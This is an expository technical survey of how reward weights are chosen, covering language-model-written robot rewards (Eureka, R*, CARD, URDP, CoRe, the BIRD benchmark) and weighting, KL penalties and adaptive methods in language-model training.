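People chose the terms of the lunar-lander and racing rewards before anyone fitted the weights, but a language model can write the whole reward function, terms and numbers together, from a task description. In each round of Eureka, a method that many later ones extend, a language model writes a batch of reward programs, a learning algorithm trains a policy on each, and the language model then revises the program whose policy scored best on the task metric. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which introduces the BIRD benchmark for such methods, notes that most of these programs are weighted sums. So the language model has to choose reward weights, as a human designer would.

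### Sensible terms, poor constants

Language models learn a lot about what picking up a cube involves from text about everyday tasks, so they can list sensible reward terms, such as moving the gripper to the cube, closing the gripper and lifting. The right numbers for these terms depend on things that such text rarely covers, including the units of each measurement, its typical size on the robot being trained, and how quickly the learning algorithm learns each skill.

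In *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment*, Zeng, Mu and Shao (2024) describe a language model asked to make a four-legged robot moonwalk. The model set the target torso height to 0.3 metres. When questioned, it replied that this value was arbitrary and needed adjusting to the robot's design.

Their own experiments separate the effect of the numbers from that of the terms. With the numbers that GPT-4 first proposed, a simulated robot arm almost never picked up a cube or inserted a peg. With the same terms and updated numbers, it succeeded almost as often as with an expert-written reward. For opening a cabinet door, though, the first numbers already led to 97% success. The experiments used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models may well choose better numbers.

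Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, argue that a language model should propose the reward terms and a numerical method should set their weights. They say that a model revising both at once gives too little attention to the terms. Separating the two also makes failures easier to diagnose, because if a policy still fails after a good search over the weights, the terms are the more likely cause.

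### Fitting the numbers to a vote

*R\** (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) extends Eureka with a separate step that fits the numbers in the reward code to pairwise preferences. The preferences come from programs, so the method needs no human judges.

1. Keep a population of reward functions, each divided into modules.
2. Have the language model rewrite some of them, and create others by moving a module from one reward function into another. The second operation doesn't use the language model and produces a quarter of each batch.
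3. Have the language model write several critic functions, which are programs that compare two short trajectory segments.
4. Let five critics vote on each pair of segments, and keep the label only if at least three agree.
5. Fit the numbers in each reward function to the labels by minimising the preference loss.
6. Use the task scores of the trained policies to decide which reward function to develop further.

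The voting rule can remove doubtful pairs only if critics may declare a tie. If each of the five critics had to choose one of the two segments, at least three would always agree, and the rule would discard nothing.

The delivery robot shows why comparisons can be easier to write than weights. Suppose the language model sets the reward for a delivery to 1 and the penalty for a bump to 10. A careful shift with seven deliveries and one bump then has a return of −3, so the robot learns to stand still, for a return of 0. A critic can prefer the careful shift to standing still without knowing exactly how many deliveries should offset a bump. Fitting the weights to that preference brings the penalty below the reward for seven deliveries, so the careful shift has the higher return.

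But a program gives the same label every time it compares the same two segments. Like the unanimous judgments in the earlier example, these labels don't determine the ratio of the weights, so the final weights depend on where the fit starts, when it stops and what limits the designer sets.

On eight robotic manipulation tasks, agents learned faster and succeeded more often with rewards from R\* than with rewards from Eureka. R\*'s rewards also outperformed human-designed ones. The comparison with Eureka doesn't isolate the effect of the fitting step, because R\* also searches for reward structures differently.

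*Efficient Preference Alignment via Pareto Exploration (Student Abstract)* (Liu, Kong and Zhang, 2026) uses human preferences to set the weights on reward terms that a language model wrote. The method, which also changes how the policy learns, outperformed expert-designed rewards on most tasks.

### Updating the numbers during training

The self-alignment method of Zeng and colleagues adjusts the numbers while the policy is still learning. In one set of tasks, it pauses every 10,000 training steps and collects five attempts by the latest policy and five older ones that cover a range of rewards. For each attempt, software lists the names and final values of the features in the reward. The language model ranks the attempts from these lists, and the method compares that ranking with the order of the attempts' returns.

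Every pair on which the two rankings disagree becomes a training example, labeled with the language model's answer. The method adds an equal number of pairs on which they agree, so that fixing one error doesn't create another. It then updates the numbers by Bayesian inference under the Bradley–Terry model and accepts the change only if it reduces the disagreement.

When the rankings agree but the policy still fails, the language model suggests which numbers to raise or lower. The method uses only the direction of each suggestion and searches for a value that preserves the ranking.

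In the cabinet tasks, a high weight on reaching the handle and a low weight on pulling it led the arm to rest its hand on the handle, because clumsy pulls lost contact and reduced the reward. The agent that stayed at the top of the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge made much the same mistake. The language model preferred attempts that pulled the handle further, so the update raised the weight on pulling.

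The weights may also keep changing after the policy has learned the behaviour they first encouraged. When the arm was learning to pick up a cube, the updates first favoured approaching it, then grasping it, and then carrying it to the goal. Zeng and colleagues warn that a new policy trained only on the final weights may not perform as well. The changing weights guide the policy through the task in stages, so the last set isn't necessarily a good estimate of how much each part of the task matters.

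The team also tested the two kinds of update separately. The table gives success rates for two tasks, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Original numbers | Ranking updates only | Suggested directions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a cabinet door | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Push a chair | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

Success at pushing the chair varied between runs, with a spread of 0.10 to 0.16. If those figures are standard deviations, the gain of 0.05 from ranking updates is about half its standard error and could easily be chance, while the gain of 0.15 from using both is about 1.8 standard errors. On the cube task, the original numbers led to 1% success, so improving them mattered far more.

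Self-alignment also beat Eureka on two of three further tasks, succeeding 100% of the time against 0% at opening a door, and 95% against 0.2% at opening scissors. However, Eureka's policies trained for only five epochs before each revision, while visible progress on these tasks often takes hundreds or thousands. Eureka may therefore have discarded good rewards before the policies had trained long enough to show progress.

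### Screening rewards and searching for weights

CARD uses trajectory comparisons to decide which reward functions to train on. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* says that the method stores successful and failed trajectories from earlier rounds and checks whether a new reward function gives the successful ones higher returns. If it doesn't, the language model revises the reward function before any training. The check resembles a TAC score with a minimum threshold. It can reject bad numbers but does not propose better ones.

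Such a check is useful only if some candidates fail it. BIRD tried a similar check, which tested whether each reward scored an expert policy higher than a random one, but dropped it after it rejected none of roughly 600 candidates. Expert and random policies differ so much that even a badly weighted reward usually scores the expert higher.

By contrast, Yang and colleagues' method, URDP, uses training runs to find good weights. The language model first writes several versions of the reward. Each term gets an uncertainty score, which is 1 minus the share of versions that contain a nearly identical term, so a term that appears in eight of ten versions scores 0.2. URDP uses these scores to remove redundant versions before training.

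Bayesian optimisation then searches for the weights of each remaining version. To measure how similar two settings are, it divides the difference in each weight by that term's uncertainty score. Common terms have lower scores, so the same change in weight counts for more and the search examines their weights more finely. Yang and colleagues intend uncertain rewards to get more rounds of search, but their pseudocode divides the number of rounds by the uncertainty score, which appears to do the reverse. They report better rewards and a more efficient search than earlier methods across 35 tasks.

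| Method | Source of the signal | What it does with the numbers | Policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R\* | Votes of critic programs | Fits them to the labels | For each reward function |
| Self-alignment | A language model's rankings | Updates them repeatedly | One continuing run |
| CARD | Stored successes and failures | Accepts or rejects the reward | Only for rewards that pass |
| URDP | Performance of trained policies | Searches for better weights | For each setting tested |

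The choice depends partly on what the designer can measure. URDP needs a reliable measure of performance and enough computing power to train many policies, but it accounts for whether an agent can learn from a set of weights. Fitting to labels takes much less computing power per setting, but it has the same weakness as the Lunar Lander fits, where rewards with nearly equal TACs led to either perfect landings or none.

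### Adding a learned residual

Better numbers can't make up for a feature that is missing from the reward code. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) therefore combines the reward that a language model writes with a second one that a neural network learns from images. Both depend on preferences from a vision-language model, which compares pairs of videos.

CoRe first uses the preferences to choose between versions of the written reward. Ni and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to hammer in a nail. Putting most of the weight on the nail's position gives the highest completion rate, but the robot may then strike the nail with the handle. CoRe chooses the version that agrees with the most preference labels, which also avoids training a policy on every candidate.

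The neural network then learns the residual reward from the same kind of labels. The vision-language model also estimates how important each video frame is, and the loss penalises the network for distributing reward across the frames very differently from these estimates. CoRe clips each of the two rewards to between −0.5 and 0.5 before adding them, so their relative weight comes from a fixed rule rather than from the preferences.

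Ni and colleagues report that CoRe outperformed existing methods on ten simulated tasks and five with a real robot. On two of the simulated tasks, sweeping and hammering, agents learned faster than with the benchmark's human-written reward. On two others, they learned slightly more slowly but reached the same level.

The simulations made the robot arm transparent in the images used to train the residual, so that the network could focus on the objects. The network therefore couldn't learn to penalise strange arm movements unless they affected the objects. Designers who care about how a robot moves would have to leave the arm visible.

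### What later rounds of search achieve

BIRD lets researchers compare these methods under similar conditions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* implements 14 methods and compares six of them, including Eureka, R\* and CARD, on robotic tasks from four collections. Most searches trained 40 policies, in five rounds of eight.

REvolve, which evolves several separate populations of rewards, did best overall. None of the other five methods consistently outperformed another, so R\* had no clear advantage over Eureka. This counts against a large general benefit from fitting the numbers, but the test is imperfect because both methods ran with half their published batch size and also differ in how they create new reward structures.

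CARD did worse than the others but used about a tenth as much training. Most of that reduction came from writing one reward per round instead of eight. Its screening step worked only on the Meta-World tasks, where the software receives a signal showing whether an attempt succeeded. On the other tasks, it passed every reward.

The gains also shrank with each round. The BIRD paper suggests this is because later rounds mainly adjust coefficients and seldom change the reward's structure. It supports this with EPIC distance, which compares two reward functions while ignoring their scale and any potential-based terms. Identical rewards score 0 and unrelated ones about 0.7.

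On Meta-World, the distance from the benchmark's reward was about 0.2 for rewards from Eureka, CARD and a third method, RDA, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Over five rounds, the average distance rose slightly. It fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. The distance was almost unrelated to how well the policies scored.

These figures show that the search wasn't moving towards the benchmark's reward, but not which parts of the code the language model changed, because a reward can change a lot and stay at the same distance from the benchmark's. Counting edits to numbers and to structure separately would test the explanation directly.

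Even if it is right, it does not explain why adjusting coefficients achieves so little. The language model may be bad at choosing them, in which case a better fitting method should help. Or the first weights may already lie in a range where the best policy stays the same, as with the bump penalties between 1 and 7. R\* has no clear advantage, which fits the second explanation better.

Later rounds do help on some tasks. With a budget of 16 reward functions, Eureka's results on seven of ten Meta-World tasks were about the same however the team divided the budget into rounds. On the other three, which were opening a drawer, inserting a peg and moving an object, writing all 16 at once gave the worst results.

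The team also tested 30 design choices by adding them to Eureka, RDA and CARD. Only four clearly helped:

- giving the language model the last four turns of its history
- summarising the feedback it receives
- judging rewards by task success
- keeping the version of each policy that earned the most under its own reward

With 30 tests at the 95% level, one or two would be expected to look significant by chance. The 30 choices did not include fitting numbers to preferences, so the study doesn't measure the effect of that step.

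### High scores and unnatural behaviour

A search that raises the benchmark score is useful only if the score reflects what people want. To check this, two members of the BIRD team watched video clips of trained policies from 22 tasks and rated how fully each policy completed the task and how natural its behaviour looked.

| Tasks | Clips | Correlation between completion ratings and benchmark scores |
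|---|---|---|
| Meta-World: moving and operating objects | 79 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo: simple simulated robots | 41 | 0.57 |
| Assistax: caring for a patient | 70 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench: walking and crawling | 67 | 0.26 |

The clearest failures came from HumanoidBench. Of 67 policies for walking or crawling, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The team then hand-wrote two simple policies that earned similar rewards by hopping backwards or rocking in place. The benchmark's reward is therefore at least partly at fault, and choosing weights to maximise it would reproduce the fault.

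On the Assistax benchmark, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well but at one point pressed on the arm with more than three kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The policy scored poorly on the benchmark's separate reward for human preferences.

Unnatural behaviour was less common across the whole sample, where 11 of the 75 clips (15%) that raters scored highly for completion looked very unnatural. The study is also small, and the raters knew its purpose. They agreed less about naturalness (correlation 0.54) than about completion (0.83), so naturalness would be a noisy label for fitting weights on many tasks.

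Part of the problem is that success rates don't record how the agent succeeded. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) introduces RDA to address this. RDA divides the instruction into subtasks, and a vision-language model scores images of the behaviour on each one. In BIRD's comparison, RDA was less consistent on Assistax and HumanoidBench, where much of what matters is hard to see.

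### When the labels share the reward's errors

A language model that misinterprets a task may write a bad reward and then approve the resulting behaviour. Suppose it treats a delivery robot's goal as making as many deliveries as possible. It sets the penalty for bumping into things too low, and all five of its critics label fast work as better than careful work. The fitted weights predict every label correctly, but the robot bumps into things more often than its owner would accept.

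Voting helps only if the critics make different mistakes. If five critics each label 70% of pairs correctly, the majority is right 84% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 70% of the time when they are all wrong about the same pairs. R\*'s critics all come from language models, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent. URDP's uncertainty scores have the same limitation, since a model can repeat a bad term in every version.

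Losses that tolerate random errors, such as Soft-TAC, don't solve this problem either, because a consistent error looks like a real preference and the fitted weights will reproduce it.

Self-alignment also can't detect features missing from the reward, because the language model ranks attempts using only the features already in it. If the reward leaves out flower beds, the descriptions of the attempts do too, and the language model's ranking can match the reward's perfectly while the robot tramples the garden. The descriptions also cover only the last step of each attempt, so, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge, the method can't judge tasks where the route matters, such as walking in an S shape.

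Using different information for the labels reduces the overlap. In CoRe, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the rewards from task descriptions, while Gemini 2.0 Flash judged videos. But video judgments also contain errors. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback* (2025) warns that vision-language models can hallucinate and that a learned reward can compound their mistakes. Its method avoids a learned reward by training the policy directly on the preferences, but it doesn't correct wrong labels.

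In the BIRD study, the vision-language judge was least accurate for the best policies. On a scale from 0 to 1, its ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 for high-scoring clips, nearly twice as much as for the others. People's ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.23 at every score level. A search that relies on the judge may therefore stop improving once its policies are fairly good, because the judge's ratings no longer show which policy is best.

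A designer can look for shared errors by asking people to judge a random sample of the labelled pairs, but the clips have to show what those people are judging. The BIRD team found that some camera angles had hidden the outcome of the task, though the judge had still scored those clips. They recorded the clips again from better angles. Human raters still gave the Assistax policies an average completion score of 0.45, compared with 0.24 on the benchmark, because the videos often didn't show whether the tool was touching the patient.

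## Reward weights in language-model training

The methods in the previous section used language models to write or judge rewards for other agents. When the agent is a language model, its policy assigns a probability to every possible answer y to a prompt, and training raises the probability of answers with high reward.

Training a language model on a reward involves weights in two places. The reward is often a weighted sum of scores, such as helpfulness and safety, minus a penalty for length. Training then subtracts a penalty, with its own coefficient, for moving away from the starting model.

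Engineers often set the weights by rules of thumb. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) trains models to answer questions in other languages from English evidence. It first gave each of three reward terms a weight of 1, then halved the weight on using the right language so that this term wouldn't dominate early training. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) divides each weight by the standard deviation of its score, then doubles the weight on covering the right topics. If the topic score has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the length score 0.4, the topic weight is 8 times the length weight, but a typical difference in topic score counts only twice as much as a typical difference in length score.

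### The KL coefficient

Let π₀ be the starting model and π the policy in training. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)],

where the sum runs over all answers. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. Training tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − τ KL(π‖π₀),

where τ is the penalty's coefficient. To find the best policy, define

p(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z,

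with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = τ ln[p(y)/π₀(y)] + τ ln Z. Substituting this into J cancels π₀ and leaves

J(π) = τ ln Z − τ KL(π‖p).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π = p. The best policy is therefore proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/τ). *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the same form.

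Only r/τ appears in this formula, so doubling every reward weight has the same effect on the best policy as halving τ. For two answers A and B, the odds are

π(A)/π(B) = [π₀(A)/π₀(B)] × exp([r(A) − r(B)]/τ).

The table shows the odds of A over B when A's reward is higher by 1.

| τ | Equally likely at the start | A starts 100 times less likely |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.027 |
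| 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.074 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 220 |

With the penalty, the best policy depends on each weight divided by τ, so the size of the weights matters as well as their ratios. Raising only the safety weight makes safety count for more relative to both helpfulness and staying close to the starting model.

Some algorithms break the link between the weights' scale and τ. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *When Rewards Disagree* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying all the weights by a constant then changes nothing, so three reward terms leave only two free ratios.

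Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same formula to train on comparisons without a separate reward model. It substitutes τ ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] + τ ln Z for the reward in the Bradley–Terry model. The Z terms cancel, so the preference loss depends only on the policy. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, τ, which the textbook calls β, is in many ways easier to tune in DPO than in reinforcement learning, but the best value still depends on the model and the data.

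The coefficient τ also determines how strongly a policy exaggerates majority opinion. Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1, and the model is equally likely to give either answer before training. At τ = 1, the best policy picks A 73% of the time, as people do. At τ = 0.1, it almost never picks B. At τ = 0.01, even a 51–49 split among people becomes 98–2 in the policy.

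Identity preference optimisation, which Calandriello and colleagues build on, limits this effect by using an answer's probability of winning a comparison as its reward. That probability lies between 0 and 1, so training can change the odds between two answers by a factor of at most exp(1/τ), even if everyone prefers the same one.

### Weights fitted to one person

No value of τ can satisfy everyone when people disagree. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, also use a 51–49 split as an example. Always giving the majority's answer leaves 49% of people unhappy every time, while sampling answers in proportion to their support leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. Their reward-feature model instead gives each person h a separate weight vector over shared features:

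r_h(x, y) = w_h·φ(x, y),

where x is the prompt. Fitting takes three steps.

1. Collect comparisons from many people, with an anonymous label for each person.
2. Train a neural network φ and one weight vector per person together, by minimising the preference loss.
3. For a new person, freeze φ and fit only a new weight vector to that person's comparisons.

The last step is the logistic regression described earlier, so its loss is convex. The method doesn't require anyone to name the features or explain their own preferences.

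Barreto and colleagues tested the method on simulated people, which let them control how much the people disagreed. Each simulated person liked or disliked each of 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs, and always chose the answer with the higher total. The network, built from the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 1.1, learned 32 features from the choices of 60 simulated people on about 61,000 pairs of answers, without being given the properties. The team then fitted weights for 500 new simulated people and measured how often the model predicted their choices on other pairs.

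| Comparisons from the new person | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A single shared reward predicted 62.6% correctly. Individual weights did about 8 percentage points better with ten comparisons and 14 points better with 30, although the 99% interval for the 30-comparison result is wide (±8 points). With five comparisons or fewer, they did worse than the shared reward. Five comparisons can't determine 32 weights, so a penalty that pulls a new person's weights towards the raters' average might prevent this.

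The gain depended on learning the features from labelled individuals. Fitting personal weights on top of features from the shared reward model gave 62.9% accuracy with ten comparisons, almost the same as using no personal weights. A network trained to predict average opinion apparently doesn't keep the information that distinguishes one person from another.

Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between training loss and loss on new people. The bound shrinks to zero as the number of raters grows, but not as each rater makes more comparisons. For a fixed total number of comparisons, it is smallest when every comparison comes from a different randomly drawn rater.

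Real people would probably need to make more comparisons, because the simulated people never made mistakes. A more realistic test used existing reward models, each trained on human judgments, in place of people. After 50 comparisons, the reward-feature model matched or significantly beat the shared reward in most cases. The team had removed the pairs on which nearly all the reward models agreed, and removing them favours personal weights.

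The experiments also did not train a language model on anyone's weights. Instead, the team generated up to 40 answers to each prompt and used each reward to select one. The simulated people preferred the answer selected by the personal reward more often than the one selected by the shared reward, and this advantage grew with the number of answers. People who answer more consistently would tend to get larger weights, so training with a fixed τ would move their models further from the starting model.

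### Sweeps of fixed weights

When one model serves everyone, the engineer must choose a single set of weights, and experiments disagree about how much the choice matters. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They tried accuracy weights of 0.5, 0.334 and 0.25, splitting the rest equally between the other two rewards. Lowering the accuracy weight from 0.5 to 0.25 changed accuracy by about one percentage point or less with each of three learning algorithms. Switching from GRPO to a simpler algorithm, REINFORCE, lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points. Clarity scores were above 0.93 in all runs, so the objectives may not have conflicted much.

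*LatentWeave* (2026) found similarly small effects in a method that optimises a model's internal representations while it answers, without training it. Four sets of weights, which put between 15% and 70% of the total on correctness, led to scores within 1.7 points of each other on two tests of reasoning about images. Putting 70% on correctness did slightly worse than equal weights.

Li and colleagues found a much larger effect. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to reason about videos, rewarding it for using the right format, succeeding at the task and keeping its answers short. The table gives results for locating an event in a video. An attempt succeeds if the predicted and true time intervals overlap by at least half of their combined span.

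| Weights (format, task, length) | Success | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 0 | 42.1% | 1,180 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 42.9% | 931 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 40.6% | 846 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 37.8% | 468 |
| Adaptive (GRAB) | 43.4% | 579 |

A moderate weight on the length reward shortened answers by a fifth without reducing accuracy, but a weight four times as large lowered accuracy by five points. The row with equal weights also doubles the format weight relative to the task weight, so the length weight isn't the only difference.

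Raising the weight on a quality can lower a model's score for that quality. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models to write process models, which are formal descriptions of workflows. When syntax received 60% of the reward weight, a Llama model's syntax score fell from 0.926 to 0.662. A Qwen model responded partly as intended, but with side effects on other qualities.

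The best policy can't behave this way. Let Φ be the feature totals of the best policy under weights w, and Φ′ those of the best policy under weights w′. Each policy is best under its own weights, so w·Φ ≥ w·Φ′ and w′·Φ′ ≥ w′·Φ. Adding the two inequalities gives

(w′ − w)·(Φ′ − Φ) ≥ 0.

If only one weight rises, the total for that weight's feature can't fall, so the Llama result is probably a failure of learning. The paper describes a collapse into a narrow range of outputs, most of which broke the syntax rules.

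Weights can also have less effect when objectives differ in difficulty. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found that if one objective is much easier than the others, a model often concentrates on it regardless of the weights. Their remedy is to give the easy reward only when the hard one reaches a threshold. For example, a short answer earns its length reward only if it is also correct. This conditional reward is like the combined feature for arriving without a collision in the driving example, since no weights on the two separate features could reproduce it. Liu and colleagues report that the conditional reward improved the prioritised objective more than a larger weight did, and that the model then followed changes in the weights more closely.

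GDPO modifies GRPO by normalising each reward before adding them, rather than after. Suppose a group contains two answers, one that satisfies neither of two requirements and a better one that satisfies one or both. GRPO gives the better answer a normalised score of 0.71 whether it satisfies one requirement or both, while GDPO gives it 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both. On a competition mathematics test, GDPO improved accuracy over GRPO by up to 6.3 percentage points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.3 for a 4-billion-parameter one.

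Better normalisation doesn't replace tuning, however. In the video experiments of Li and colleagues, GDPO with equal weights reached 41.6%, while GRPO reached 40.6% with equal weights and 42.9% with tuned weights.

### Weights that adapt during training

Several methods shift weight towards the rewards on which the model still scores poorly. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) keeps a running average of each reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, and defines the reward's headroom as 1 minus that average. The weights are proportional to exp(headroom/T), where a smaller T makes them differ more. With T = 0.2, two rewards with running averages of 0.9 and 0.5 get weights of 12% and 88%. *JudgePanel* (2026) uses a similar rule to train a small model that judges answers, and reports better results than with fixed weights.

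These weights reflect how far each score is from its target, which may have little to do with how important the objective is. If the model can never meet an objective, its score stays short of the target and the objective keeps receiving weight.

Lu and colleagues tested a different rule, which multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2 and so keeps the ratios between the weights the same. The factor is larger when the latest version of the model achieves a trade-off that no earlier version matched. They compared this rule with fixed weights nine times, covering three algorithms and three sets of weights. The rule produced higher accuracy in seven comparisons, shorter answers in six, and greater clarity in six, but it improved all three in only four.

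The GRPO results cast doubt on even this modest advantage. If GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, as it normally does, the common factor cancels and the rule can't affect training. Yet the GRPO runs with and without the rule differed by up to 1.8 points in accuracy and 82 tokens in length, so differences of that size may be due to chance.

Lu and colleagues' second method does change the ratios, using each objective's gradient to estimate how much learning on that objective contributes to overall improvement. It achieved better trade-offs between accuracy, length and clarity than all three fixed sets of weights, but a wider search might have found a better fixed set than these three.

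Li and colleagues made a stronger comparison by testing their method, GRAB, against the best fixed weights they could find. GRAB computes new weights α for every group of answers by minimising αᵀCα, where C contains the correlations between the rewards within the group. The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1. GRAB gives little weight to rewards that largely repeat another reward and more to rewards that conflict with the others. For example, if format has a correlation of 0.5 with task success and 0 with length, and task success and length have a correlation of −0.5, GRAB gives format no weight and the other two half each.

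GRAB scored higher than the tuned fixed weights on seven of nine accuracy measures and lower on two, though most differences were less than a point. It also used 13% to 39% fewer tokens. On all nine measures, it did better than a method that adjusted a single length coefficient throughout training to reach about the same answer length.

Some or all of GRAB's gain may have come from its average weights rather than from adapting the weights to each group. When all three rewards varied within a group, the weights averaged 0.15 for format, 0.39 for the task and 0.46 for length, but the sweep didn't test those averages as fixed weights. GRAB's formula also doesn't include the designer's priorities. When only two rewards vary, it always weights them equally, even if the designer cares far more about one.

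### Correcting the gradient

Another approach keeps the designer's weights but changes the direction of each training step. Suppose one objective improves fastest in the direction (1, 0) and another in the direction (−0.6, 0.8). Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a step of (0.68, 0.16), which makes the second objective worse. A step along (0.5, 1) would improve both.

RACO, the method in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), trains directly on preferences, with a separate DPO loss for each objective. It adds a correction to the weighted step to favour the objective improving least, and limits each objective's share of the correction to the weight the designer gave that objective.

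The team tested RACO on summaries, with quality and conciseness as the objectives. People had preferred the longer summary in 60% of the 92,858 training pairs, so the objectives directly conflicted. The team trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B models with weights on quality from 0.2 to 0.8. Across this range, RACO reached better trade-offs than a plain weighted sum of the losses. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all the methods improved quality on the Llama model, but only RACO also improved conciseness.

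The results were less uniform for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-5.1 judged RACO's answers against those of two rival methods, one of them the weighted sum, on four Qwen and Gemma models. RACO won more than half the time in all eight comparisons when helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, but in only five when the weights were equal. The judge's instructions put harmlessness first, which doesn't match a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness. Some of RACO's wins at that weight may therefore come from giving harmlessness more influence than the designer asked for.

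RACO also keeps the weighted sum. Chen and colleagues prove that any point where training settles is a stationary point of the same weighted loss, where the gradient is zero. The method can only change the path that training takes and which of these points it reaches. The size of its correction also needs tuning, and ranged from 0.4 for the Qwen and Llama instruction-tuned models to 0.8 for the base models.
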